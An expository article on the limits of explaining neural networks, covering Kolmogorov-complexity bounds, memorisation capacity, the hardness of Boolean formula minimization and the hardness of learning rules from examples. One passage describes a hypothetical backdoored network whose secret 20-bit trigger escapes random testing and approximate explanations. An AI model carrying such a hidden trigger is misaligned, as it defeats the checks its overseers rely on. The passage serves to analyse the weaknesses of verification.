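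If, for every distribution of inputs, some shallow tree is right clearly more than half the time, then von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory implies that any finite set of inputs has a random mixture of shallow trees in which clearly more than half are right on each input. A fixed number of trees can then be drawn from the mixture so that their majority vote is right on every input in the set, and stacking these trees gives a single tree that computes the vote. Its depth does not depend on the number of inputs, so the set can be large enough to represent the whole distribution to any desired accuracy.

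If they cannot, then for every depth, all trees of that depth fail on some distribution. Bressan and colleagues mix infinitely many of these distributions into one, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. The harder distributions can have ever smaller weights, so that they matter only when high accuracy is required.

For a network with n input bits, the third case always applies, because a tree of depth n computes any function exactly. Only the size of the constant matters, and the general theory is of little use for estimating it. For the majority function on 21 bits, at least 11 input bits always agree with the output, so under every distribution some single bit matches the output with probability at least 11/21. That meets the requirement with a margin of 1/42. But the explicit depth bound that Bressan and colleagues derive from such a margin exceeds 1,000 at 10% error, even though a tree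 of depth 21 computes the function exactly.

An approximate explanation can also do harm when weights are small. Imagine a network that follows a simple rule except when 20 particular bits spell out a secret pattern, in which case it always answers yes. On uniform inputs the pattern turns up about once in a million, so leaving it out costs an error of at most 0.0001%. The earlier check with 26,500 random inputs would have only about a 2.5% chance of including the pattern, but someone who knows it can supply it at will. The tolerance for error permits this omission, even though an exact DNF would need just one extra term to describe the behaviour. One remedy is to measure the error under a distribution that gives dangerous inputs more weight, but that requires some idea of which inputs are dangerous. Requiring small error under *every* distribution amounts to requiring an exact explanation,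 since a distribution may put all its weight on a single input.

### A floor for every language

The other way to shorten an explanation is to enrich its language. For majority, one short sentence replaces 352,716 terms without any error. But a limit applies to every language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A complete explanation of f in any precise language, combined with an interpreter for that language, is a program that computes f. The explanation's length is therefore at least K(f) minus the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning shows that switching from one programming language to another changes K by at most a constant. It is always possible to invent a language that expresses the network's whole behaviour in one word, but the interpreter then has to contain that word's definition.

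Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. For a model f, Rao defines the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve, and the shortest program that achieves a given error. The central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation significantly shorter than K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. This is because an explanation that agreed with f everywhere would itself be a program for f, and K(f) would be smaller than assumed. The theorem guarantees only a single disagreement, perhaps among 2ⁿ inputs, so it does not rule out a short explanation that is nearly always right.

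If an explanation may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of inputs, nearly all Boolean functions of n input bits still need explanations of about (1 − H(ε))·2ⁿ bits, where H(ε) = −ε·log₂ε − (1−ε)·log₂(1−ε). This follows from counting, as in Blais and Tan's lower bound, because a single explanation is within error ε of at most about 2^(H(ε)·2ⁿ) functions. For 20 input bits, where the truth table has 1,048,576 bits, that is about 557,000 bits at 10% error and 198,000 bits at 25%. Rao claims that for nearly every random Boolean function, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the truth table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false, because storing three quarters of the truth table and answering the remaining inputs with whichever constant fits them better gives an error of at most 1/8. Rao also claims that any explanation shorter than K(f) has a positive average error.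 This fails if some inputs have probability zero, because the explanation can ignore whatever f does there.

Rao extends the analysis to functions with continuous inputs whose output changes by at most L times the distance moved. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cells and giving one value for each. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, this requires 64 cells for two inputs and about 10¹² for ten. Rao states a lower bound for *every* function of this kind, but a constant function is a counterexample, since it needs only one value for any number of inputs. The exponential growth applies to the hardest functions of this kind, and a trained network may or may not be one of them.

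### Counting everything an explanation needs

A short rule can look like a great compression when most of the information needed to reproduce the behaviour is stored outside it. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers explanations that a user must be able to run and check without the original model. It counts the rule together with decoders, adapters for the inputs and outputs, selectors that determine which rule applies in which region, corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong, and a certificate for checking the result.

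If the package exactly explains a finite record of inputs and outputs, it can be compiled into a program that reproduces that record. The program converts each input into the terms the rules use, selects the rule for that region, applies it, looks up any correction and converts the answer back. Apart from a constant overhead, the package therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the record.

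Suppose an image classifier seems to follow the rule "if wheel and windscreen, then answer car". The rule takes up about 40 characters, or 320 bits. If recognising wheels and windscreens in pixels takes two small networks with a million 8-bit parameters each, the full explanation takes about 16 million bits, 50,000 times as many as the rule alone. In experiments on a variety of models, the paper found large gaps of this kind once it counted the omitted parts.

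Corrections also lengthen an explanation. If a rule is wrong on 1% of a million inputs, listing the exceptions takes about 80,000 bits, or eight bits per exception, unless they follow a pattern. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a general inequality for probabilistic predictions: the complexity of an output, given the input, is at most the length of the predictive program plus the number of bits needed to encode what the prediction leaves open, up to a constant. Specifying the actual output takes one further bit if the program gives it a probability of 1/2, and ten if the probability is 1/1,024.

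An approximate explanation therefore saves length only if its errors are easy to describe or the user can tolerate them. Local explanations, which cover only a region of the input space, have a similar limit. Rao proves that they can be much simpler than global ones, but a collection of them explains the whole model briefly only if the rule for choosing which one applies is also simple.

Leaving out the wheel detector is a reasonable way to shorten an explanation meant for people, since they can already recognise wheels. But this assumes that the classifier's "wheel" is the same as the reader's. If the classifier also responds to round clocks, the difference belongs in the corrections, and finding it requires examining the detector.

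### Memorised data

Nobody knows K(f) for most networks, and no algorithm can compute it in general. But we can estimate it for a network that has memorised random data. By the counting argument, an exact explanation of such a network must almost always be about as long as the data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a language model can store. They trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits it takes to encode the dataset using the trained model, and subtracted this from the dataset's total bits to get the amount the model had stored. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

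Their largest listed model, with 6.86 million parameters, stored 25.1 million bits when trained at 16-bit precision. Any replacement that makes exactly the same predictions would shorten the encoding of the data by the same amount, so it must be about 25.1 million bits long. As plain text, it would fill about 1,570 pages of 2,000 characters each. Tolerating errors shortens the replacement only in proportion, so one that may omit half of the sequences still needs about half of the pages.

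At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 1.8 million pages. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, and other measurements give different rates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers trained on random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the literature as 2 to 4. The rate also depends on training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li found one bit per parameter when the model saw each fact 100 times and two bits when it saw each fact 1,000 times.

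Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea of a fixed rate. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each, and found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation. In these experiments the vocabulary grows with the number of facts, so the table grows too, and it can hold much of the information. No model can store more bits than all its parameters contain. If real capacities are higher than earlier estimates, a model that uses its full capacity needs a longer explanation.

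However, a model's capacity does not determine what it stores. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text, the models stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. A complete account must also describe those patterns, but nobody knows how briefly they can be stated. Basareh and colleagues likewise found that facts with regularities take up less room. For instance, if a relation is symmetric, one rule replaces half the list of facts.

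The minimum of 28.8 billion bits therefore applies only to a model filled with random data. The minimum for an ordinary language model may be far lower, but an explanation of that length would probably still be too long for a person to read. If arbitrary details such as names, dates and telephone numbers took up 1% of the 28.8 billion bits, a complete explanation would need 18,000 pages for them. An explanation could instead refer to an encyclopaedia ("it gives the date of birth listed there"), but the encyclopaedia would then count towards the explanation's length, as would a list of the dates that the model gets wrong.

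### Large networks with short programs

Networks are often much larger than the shortest program for what they do, so a network's size is no evidence that its explanation must be long. Rao concludes from the complexity gap theorem that nothing simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. That is true if "the model" means the function, but not if it means the file of weights. For example, the one-layer parity network for 20 bits has 440 weights and thresholds, but one sentence describes its behaviour completely.

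The memorisation experiments support the objection. Morris and colleagues found that a 16-bit parameter holds about 3.5 bits of random data, and a 32-bit parameter only 3.8. Most of the bits in the file therefore store none of the data, even when the model can memorise no more. The objection also limits what follows from Rao's theorem about regulation, which states that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The conflict arises for systems whose behaviour is complex, and Rao's own results allow a perfect short explanation of any function that a short program can compute.

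A short program need not be a useful explanation. If a network has learned a board game purely by playing against itself, and the computation is reproducible, then the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed determine every weight. Together they could fit in a megabyte, even for a network with a hundred million parameters. They describe the network completely and exactly, but they don't explain why it rates one move above another. Even finding out which move it rates highest would require repeating the whole training run, which Kolmogorov complexity allows because it puts no limit on how long a program may run. For a language model, this kind of description does not even save space, because it must include the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about seven terabytes.

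## Finding the shortest formula equivalent to a given one

Kolmogorov complexity offers no general method for finding a short program, even when one exists. Formulas are easier to handle because an algorithm can always check whether two of them agree on every input. Suppose someone has already written a network's behaviour as a formula and only wants to shorten it without changing any of its outputs.

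### Minimum Equivalent Expression

The input to Minimum Equivalent Expression (MEE) is a formula φ, built from AND, OR and NOT, and a number k. The question is whether some formula with at most k occurrences of variables agrees with φ on every input. For example, the DNF for the majority of three bits has six occurrences, and the equivalent formula (x∧y)∨(z∧(x∨y)) has five, so the answer for k = 5 is yes. The answer for k = 4 is no. All three variables must occur, so in a formula with at most four occurrences, at least two of them, say x and y, would occur only once, and their branches would meet at a single gate. That gate would have to be an AND because the majority is x∧y when z = 0, and also an OR because the majority is x∨y when z = 1, which is impossible.

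MEE is in Σ₂ᵖ because the guessed formula need not be longer than φ, and comparing the two on any one input takes polynomial time.

It is also easy to show that MEE is at least as hard as deciding whether two formulas H₁ and H₂ are equivalent. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* combines them, using new variables z₁ to z_N, into

G = (H₁∧H₂) ∨ ((H₁∨H₂) ∧ z₁ ∧ … ∧ z_N).

If H₁ and H₂ are equivalent, G is equivalent to H₁. If they differ on some input, G equals z₁∧…∧z_N on that input, so every formula for G must contain all N new variables. When H₁ and H₂ each have 100 variable occurrences and N is a million, the shortest formula for G has either at most 100 occurrences or at least a million. Therefore, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can reliably estimate, even roughly, the length of the shortest equivalent formula.

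A SAT solver searches for an input that a formula accepts, so it can test whether two formulas are equivalent by looking for an input on which they differ. But if MEE is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even a perfect and instant SAT solver would not make it solvable in polynomial time, unless Σ₂ᵖ is easier than researchers believe.

### From 1979 to 2026

Michael Garey and David Johnson listed the exact difficulty of MEE as an open problem in their 1979 book on NP-completeness. For years the best lower bound was coNP-hardness. *The minimization problem for Boolean formulas* (Hemaspaandra and Wechsung, 1997) improved it to hardness for "parallel access to NP", the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve by sending a SAT solver one batch of questions. Christopher Umans then proved that finding the smallest DNF equivalent to a given DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (first presented in 1998, published in full in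 2001).

David Buchfuhrer and Umans settled both the general case and the case of formulas with any fixed number of layers from three upwards in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008). They used a Turing reduction, which can call a minimizer several times and compute with the results. A many-one reduction is stricter because it must translate each instance into a single question with the same answer. A Turing reduction is enough for the conclusion about SAT solvers, since a fast minimizer could handle the extra calls too.

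The proof needed several questions because its construction contains a DNF whose smallest equivalent formula has an unknown size, as Buchfuhrer (2008) explains in a master's thesis, *The complexity of formula minimization*. The reduction finds that size by binary search, then uses a final question to decide the original problem. Buchfuhrer knew of no simple modification that would avoid the search. Jaakkola (2026) presents one, which the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered, in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*.

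### How a short formula yields a small cover

Both proofs start from Succinct Set Cover, which Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In Jaakkola's version, the input is a list of DNFs θ₁, …, θₙ with at most three literals per term. Each accepts at least one input, and together they accept every input. The question is whether some k of them, with k < n, already accept every input. A small example is

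θ₁ = a, θ₂ = ¬a, θ₃ = b.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are enough, and no single one is.

The reduction introduces a switch pᵢ for each θᵢ and two further variables, q and r. For the example it builds these formulas:

- η = ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃, which is true when some switch is off.
- τ = (p₁∧a) ∨ (p₂∧¬a) ∨ (p₃∧b), which is true when some θᵢ with its switch on accepts.
- δ = η ∧ τ.
- φ = δ ∨ (r ∧ (¬q ∨ η)).

The second copy of η, next to ¬q, can shrink. In the example, it does not need ¬p₃. The second copy matters only when δ is false and q = r = 1. If some switch is off and δ is false, then τ is false, so every θᵢ whose switch is on rejects. But θ₁ or θ₂ always accepts, so p₁ or p₂ must be off, and ¬p₁∨¬p₂ is already true. The same argument works for any cover, so a small cover gives a short formula.

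The harder direction is to show that no cleverly different formula is short when there is no small cover. Jaakkola controls the possible formulas by giving the variables weights. Let s be the total size of the θᵢ. Their variables weigh 1, each switch weighs W = s + 1, and q and r weigh M = (3n + 1)W each. In the example s = 3, W = 4 and M = 40, so φ weighs 80 for q and r, 36 for nine occurrences of switches and 3 for the rest, 119 in all. The budget is

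K = 2M + (2n + k)W + s,

which is 115 for k = 2 and 111 for k = 1. Dropping ¬p₃ saves 4 and meets the first budget exactly.

MEE counts every occurrence of a variable as one, so the reduction replaces a variable of weight w by an AND of w new variables. The example becomes a formula with 94 variables and 119 occurrences, and the question for k = 2 is whether 115 occurrences are enough. A formula for the expanded function cannot be shorter than the minimum weight of a formula for φ. Given any formula for the expanded function, we can keep the least frequent variable in each block and set the others to 1. The resulting formula computes φ, and its weight is at most the length of the formula we started with.

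Now suppose that some formula ψ is equivalent to φ and within the budget. We can move the negations in ψ down to the variables without increasing its size. The proof then extracts a cover in four steps.

1. Both q and r occur exactly once in ψ. With all switches on, φ reduces to r∧¬q, so ψ must contain both. A third occurrence would bring the weight to at least 3M, which exceeds K (120 against 115 in the example).
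2. Without getting longer, ψ can take the form α ∨ (r∧β), where r is in neither α nor β. Follow the path from r to the output, and collect in α everything that joins it at an OR gate and in β everything that joins it at an AND gate. A part that joins at an OR gate blocks the influence of r whenever it is true. With q = 0, φ depends on r wherever δ is false, so such a part can be true only where δ is true. (The case q = 1 follows, because q occurs only as ¬q.) This justifies the rearrangement. Setting r = 0 then shows that α is equivalent to δ, and setting r = 1 shows that δ∨β is equivalent to ¬q∨η.
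3. Since α computes δ, it must contain every switch both plain and negated, which costs 2nW. After q and r, the budget leaves kW + s for everything else. This is less than (k + 1)W, so β mentions at most k switches.
4. The θᵢ that belong to those switches form a cover. If they did not, some input would make all of them reject. On that input, turn on exactly the switches that β mentions, turn the others off, and set q = 1. Then δ is false and η is true, so β must be true. Next, turn on the remaining switches. This cannot affect β, which does not mention them, but η is now false, so β should be false as well, a contradiction.

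In the example, a formula of weight 111 would therefore give a cover with one member. No such cover exists, so there is no such formula. The choice of W also removes the obstacle from 2008, because one switch outweighs all the θᵢ together. How far the θᵢ could shrink therefore does not matter, and no unknown size has to be found first.

### The shortest formula as the best explanation

Jaakkola's interest in MEE came from explainable AI. A completely faithful explanation of φ must determine the answer on every input, so it is effectively another formula for the same function. All such explanations are equally accurate and differ only in how easy they are to understand. If we measure ease of understanding by formula size, finding the best global explanation is exactly MEE.

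The weak step is using a formula's size to measure how easy it is to understand. Counting only variables makes ¬¬¬¬x as good an explanation as x, and ¬(¬x∧¬y) as good as x∨y. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) avoids these ties by counting negations and connectives too. The shortest formula then depends on which connectives the language has. In *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers* (2023), Calò and Levy also allow "implies", which shortens ¬x∨y (four symbols) to x→y (three). They want short formulas as a starting point for automatic translation into English and expect shorter ones to give better text, but their experiments measure only length and computing time.

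MEE also fixes the language and the tolerance for error. The broader definitions of Jaakkola and colleagues cover a small decision tree that explains a neural network, or an explanation within a stated distance of the model. Finding the smallest formula equivalent to a given network is at least as hard as MEE, because every formula converts into a ReLU network of similar size.

Allowing errors, however, can make these hard instances trivial. In the expanded example, each switch is an AND of four bits, and φ accepts only about 9% of uniformly random inputs. The explanation "always no" is therefore right about 91% of the time. With 20 formulas θᵢ instead of three, each switch is an AND of at least 21 bits, and φ accepts fewer than one input in 100,000. The proof depends on requiring exact faithfulness, so it does not show that finding a short, nearly faithful formula is hard.

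### Settling for nearly the shortest

We can also relax the task by keeping exact faithfulness but accepting a formula somewhat longer than the shortest. Jaakkola's construction gives little evidence that this is hard, because φ itself is always less than 17% longer than its shortest equivalent. Buchfuhrer called the 2008 reductions "quite fragile" and could not derive any hardness of approximation from them. H₁ and H₂ together do rule out good approximation by a fast algorithm alone, but not by one with a perfect SAT solver.

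The limits are much stronger for DNFs. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems*, prove that, for any ε > 0, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate the smallest DNF equivalent to a given DNF of size n to within a factor of n^(1/3−ε). Umans's earlier method gave n^(1/4−ε). For a rule list with a million literals, the cube root is 100, but this only indicates the scale because the theorem concerns growth as n increases.

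Their proof starts from the problem of taking a DNF and a term X that forces it to be true, and finding the shortest part of X that still does so. (Finding the shortest reason for a single decision is a similar problem.) Umans had shown that this length is hard to approximate, and later tools raised the factor to n^(1−ε). To extend the result to DNF size, Dick and Umans build a new DNF with a fixed part that needs m terms. For each literal of X, they add m versions of a further term, each with its own new variable. If the shortest part of X has k literals, the smallest equivalent DNF has m(k + 1) terms. With only one version per literal, it would have about m + k terms, and differences in k would have little effect on the total. The new DNF has size about n³, so a factor close to n becomes a factor close to the cube root of the new DNF's size.

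A more modest way to simplify a rule list is to delete redundant rules and leave the others unchanged. Dick and Umans show that approximating the best result within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. When size is measured in literals and the DNF depends on all its variables, they also give a randomized algorithm that nearly matches this limit, achieving a factor of about √n with a perfect SAT solver. If there are at least √n variables, the algorithm returns the list unchanged, because every equivalent list must mention all of them. Otherwise it builds a new list greedily, adding at each step the rule with the fewest literals per newly accepted input.

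### Starting from the full truth table

If the input is the complete truth table, with N = 2ⁿ rows for n bits, the problem drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, because the "for all inputs" condition can be checked row by row in time polynomial in the length of the input. The function is no simpler, but the algorithm is allowed more time because its input is much longer. For 60 input bits, the table has more than 10¹⁸ rows.

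William Masek proved in the 1970s that finding the smallest DNF for a given truth table is NP-complete, but he never published the proof. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a much simpler one. Approximation is also far easier from a table. A greedy method lists every term that accepts only inputs the function accepts and would no longer do so if any literal were removed. It then repeatedly chooses the term that covers the most inputs not yet covered. The result has at most O(log N) times as many terms as the optimum, or about 15 times as many for 20 bits. The paper constructs functions on which the greedy method does exceed the optimum by a factor proportional to log N. It also shows that no efficient algorithm achieves a factor below (log N)^γ, for some constant γ > 0, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm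 only slightly slower than polynomial.

*Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) gives an efficient method for finding the smallest DNF from the truth table when the function is monotone or becomes monotone after negating some inputs. Majority is one such function, although its smallest DNF is very large. For general functions, Allender and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient way to decide if a DNF with log N terms exists. For 20 input bits, that means a list of 20 rules, about the length a reader might accept.

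Richer languages are less well understood. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) cites a hardness proof for general formulas that relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. For circuits, Kabanets and Cai argue in *Circuit minimization problem* (2000) that an efficient algorithm is unlikely. They also show that a proof of NP-completeness would imply circuit lower bounds that seem beyond known techniques.

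### Proving that an input is unnecessary

The simplest kind of needless complexity is an input that never affects the decision, but even this can be hard to prove. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considers a fixed system, described by a circuit, and asks which inputs can be removed so that the rest still determine every decision. Checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete. To see why, take any formula F and add an input x₀, so that the system outputs ¬x₀∨F. The new input is unnecessary exactly when F is always true. Two cases that differ only in one input and receive different decisions prove that the input is needed, whereas proving it unnecessary requires ruling out every such pair.

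If all combinations of inputs can occur, the smallest sufficient set is unique and contains exactly the inputs that matter. Deciding whether it has at most k members is coNP-complete. If some combinations cannot occur, there may be a choice of which inputs to leave out. For example, when two sensors always agree, either can be left out, but not both. Simas proves that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k inputs exists is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even when all combinations can occur, no efficient algorithm can always distinguish a system that needs one input from a system that needs all of them, unless P = NP.

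These results concern the number of inputs, which is only a lower bound on a formula's length. A formula can be longer than necessary even when every input matters, as the six-literal DNF for majority is. Proving that a formula is as short as possible requires ruling out every shorter one. In 2008, Buchfuhrer listed the exact difficulty of deciding whether a formula is as short as possible as an open problem, even for DNFs.

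In an experiment by Simas, a decision tree with 121 leaves classified images of handwritten digits from 16 blocks, each with four brightness levels. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about four billion. Some of the additional inputs are implausible as handwriting, so the right number depends on which images the explanation has to cover. Unlike an arbitrary circuit, a decision tree allows a shortcut for checking all possible inputs. Each leaf covers a box of inputs with one prediction, so it was enough to compare pairs of leaves with different predictions, of which there are at most 7,260.

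### Why minimizers often succeed

Engineers have minimized formulas since the 1950s, because smaller circuits cost less. Buchfuhrer notes that heuristics routinely handle fairly large instances in circuit design. They usually look for a short equivalent formula without proving it is the shortest. Many remove redundant terms, a task that is hard even to approximate in the worst case. The same approach can help someone who wants an explanation, because each removal that passes an equivalence check leaves the formula's behaviour unchanged.

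*Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* gives polynomial-time algorithms for some restricted languages, namely formulas that use only OR, only AND or only exclusive-or. With OR or exclusive-or, setting one variable to 1 and all others to 0 shows whether that variable matters. The same test works for AND with 0 and 1 swapped. Minimization can become hard again when the language is slightly more expressive. It is NP-complete for an AND of Horn clauses, which are clauses with at most one unnegated literal each.

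Calò and Levy tested exact minimization on 100 random formulas of each size from 1 to 20 symbols, with at most about four variables. They compared three methods:

- Brute force lists all formulas in order of size and checks each one on all assignments.
- The second method leaves each equivalence check to a SAT solver.
- The third writes the whole question, "is there a formula such that for all inputs…", as a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) and gives it to a solver for such formulas.

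All three usually took less than a second, and the QBF solver was clearly the fastest overall. For the other two, a few difficult formulas raised the average to about an hour near size 20, even though Calò and Levy left out runs that reached the 20,000-second time limit. One reason the solvers are usually fast is that wrong candidates are rarely hard to rule out. If a candidate disagrees with the target on about half of the inputs, testing one or two inputs is usually enough to show that it is wrong. Checking equivalence is then easy on average, even though the problem is coNP-complete.

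The length of the shortest formula predicted the running time better than the length of the original. The random formulas were highly redundant, and their average minimized size grew only like the square root of the original size. A search that tries shorter formulas first finishes early if a short equivalent exists, but slows down quickly as the shortest equivalent gets longer. With 20 variables and only AND and OR, there are about 700 million formulas with five variable occurrences and 2.5 × 10¹⁹ with ten. A QBF solver does not have to list the candidates one by one, but the formulas in these experiments were much smaller than any formula for a network with hundreds of inputs.

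## Learning rules of a required form from examples

A minimizer needs the whole function as input, either as a formula or a truth table. Someone who can only observe a network has just a list of its inputs and outputs. A fairly short list is enough to identify a good small rule set, but the time it takes to find one depends heavily on the form the rules must have.

### Graph colouring as a rule-learning problem

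In the 1980s Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed that finding a three-term DNF that fits a list of examples is NP-hard. They started from three-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Their reduction turns a graph with n vertices into n-bit examples. Each vertex gives an accepted example with a 0 at its own position, and each edge gives a rejected example with 0s at the positions of its two ends. All other bits are 1.

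For five vertices in a ring, the examples are:

| Vertex | Accepted example | Edge | Rejected example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01111 | 1–2 | 00111 |
| 2 | 10111 | 2–3 | 10011 |
| 3 | 11011 | 3–4 | 11001 |
| 4 | 11101 | 4–5 | 11100 |
| 5 | 11110 | 5–1 | 01110 |

Colour vertices 1 and 3 red, 2 and 4 blue, and 5 green. Each colour becomes a term, the AND of the variables of all vertices that do *not* have that colour:

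(x₂∧x₄∧x₅) ∨ (x₁∧x₃∧x₅) ∨ (x₁∧x₂∧x₃∧x₄).

The first term, for red, accepts 01111 and 11011 because their only 0s are at red vertices. It rejects every edge example because at least one end of each edge is not red, so the example has a 0 for a variable in the term. The terms for the other two colours likewise accept the vertex examples of their own colour and reject every edge example, so the DNF fits all ten examples.

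Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the examples gives a colouring, in which each vertex is coloured by the first term that accepts its example. If the two ends i and j of an edge had the same colour, one term would accept both their examples. These examples differ at positions i and j, so the term cannot contain xᵢ or xⱼ, plain or negated, because that literal would be false on one of the two. The edge's example agrees with both at all other positions, so the term would accept it too, which contradicts its label.

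The same argument works for any number of colours, so the smallest DNF that fits the examples has exactly as many terms as the graph needs colours. A ring of five vertices needs three colours, so no two-term DNF fits the table above.

A PAC learner that returns three-term DNFs could therefore solve the colouring problem. As Servedio explains, the learner draws examples uniformly from the list, and one checks whether its answer fits the whole list. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the list has n + m examples, so requiring an error below 1/(n + m) rules out any mistake. Because the learner relies on random examples and may occasionally fail, the conclusion involves RP, the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a yes-answer but never gives a false one. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm learns three-term DNFs properly.

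### The same examples without the required form

An improper learner can easily learn three-term DNFs because it may return an equivalent AND of clauses with at most three literals each (a 3-CNF). For 20 input bits there are 9,920 such clauses, and about 138,000 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. That is a hundred times as many examples as it takes to learn the rule as a three-term DNF. But the improper learner finishes in seconds, and nobody knows a comparably fast method that finds the three terms in every case.

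The graph examples are even easier to predict. A single step neuron that fires when at least n − 1 bits are 1 labels all of them correctly, whatever the graph. So does a DNF with n terms, each of which leaves out a different variable. Neither requires colouring the graph, and the difficulty lies entirely in reducing the n rules to three.

Anyone who wants to explain a network is in a similar position, because the network already predicts its own answers perfectly and only the readable form is missing. Access to the network may not help much. If it is that one neuron, its weights are all 1 and contain no information about the graph, yet finding three rules that match its output on the listed inputs is still NP-hard.

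Strictly speaking, the computational difficulty comes from prescribing the rules' form and length, not from requiring them to be readable. For the ring, the 3-CNF learner could also return (x₁∨x₂)∧(x₂∨x₃)∧(x₃∨x₄)∧(x₄∨x₅)∧(x₅∨x₁), or "no two neighbours are both 0", which is arguably easier to read than the three-term DNF. But on a graph with 300 edges, the same method gives 300 clauses, and three rules then seem preferable.

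### Longer answers and larger errors

Pitt and Valiant's reduction does not rule out a learner that returns ten rules instead of three, or one that gets some examples wrong. Later results rule out many such learners. Most of these results are in three papers: *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007), *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* (Khot and Saket, 2008), and *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019). A halfspace is a step neuron. The table lists what a polynomial-time learner cannot achieve in general. In the error column, n is the number of vertices of a graph used in the proof, and m is the number of sets in a covering problem.

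| Rule behind the examples | Answers that remain too hard to find | Error that remains too hard to reach | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF with 2 terms | DNF with any constant number of terms | any constant below 1/2 | Khot and Saket |
| DNF with 2 terms | any function of a constant number of step neurons | any constant below 1/2 | Ghoshal and Saket |
| DNF of polynomial size | OR of polynomially many step neurons | 1/n⁶ | Alekhnovich and colleagues |
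| AND of 2 step neurons | AND of a constant number of step neurons | less than one example in the list | Alekhnovich and colleagues |
| Decision tree with s leaves | tree with s^k leaves, for any constant k | less than 1/(5m) | Alekhnovich and colleagues |

The first four rows assume NP ≠ RP, and the last needs a stronger assumption.

Two-colouring a graph is easy, so the results for two terms need hypergraphs, in which an edge can join three vertices. A colouring is valid if no edge has all its vertices the same colour. The translation into examples works as before, with three 0s for each edge. Irit Dinur, Oded Regev and Clifford Smyth had proved that even when two colours are enough, finding a valid colouring with any constant number of colours is NP-hard. So even when two rules fit the data perfectly, no fast algorithm can always find a set of a hundred rules that does, unless P = NP.

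That argument requires a perfect fit. Khot and Saket removed the requirement with a different construction, and Ghoshal and Saket describe its basic building block. The inputs are M bits Xᵢ and several groups of M bits Yᵢ. In an accepted example, all the X bits and all the bits of one randomly chosen group are 1. In a rejected example, a coin toss for each i determines whether Xᵢ or the Yᵢ of one random group is 1, and everything else is 0. For any fixed i, the rule "Xᵢ is 1, and so is Yᵢ in some group" classifies every example correctly, and its negation is a two-term DNF. The full proof links many such blocks through a constraint puzzle, so finding a good short rule amounts to solving the puzzle.

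A step neuron can sort the examples of one block without finding any of these rules. With M = 100, accepted examples have 100 X bits equal to 1 and rejected ones have about 50, so a neuron that checks whether more than 75 of them are 1 is almost always right. To rule out such shortcuts, Ghoshal and Saket added noise and changed the examples so that each bit is 1 equally often in accepted and rejected ones. With these examples, a network with any constant number of hidden step neurons is too hard to find, however its output combines them.

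Moving up once more in expressive power, to quadratic polynomials in the input bits, makes the problem easy again. If we count the false literals in each of the DNF's two terms, the product of the two counts is a quadratic polynomial that equals 0 exactly when the DNF accepts the input. Linear programming can find a suitable polynomial in polynomial time. The polynomial predicts the answers very well, but for 20 bits it has 211 coefficients, and few people would call that an explanation.

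Ghoshal and Saket's examples also show that approximate explanations can be hard to find. Whenever a two-term DNF fits the examples perfectly, a single conjunction fits all but a small fraction ζ of them, where ζ can be any positive constant. So even if one conjunction matches 99% of a network's answers, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a conjunction, or a function of a few step neurons, that matches 51% of them (unless NP = RP). The elimination algorithm fails here because a single accepted example that violates the rule can make it remove a literal that belongs in the rule.

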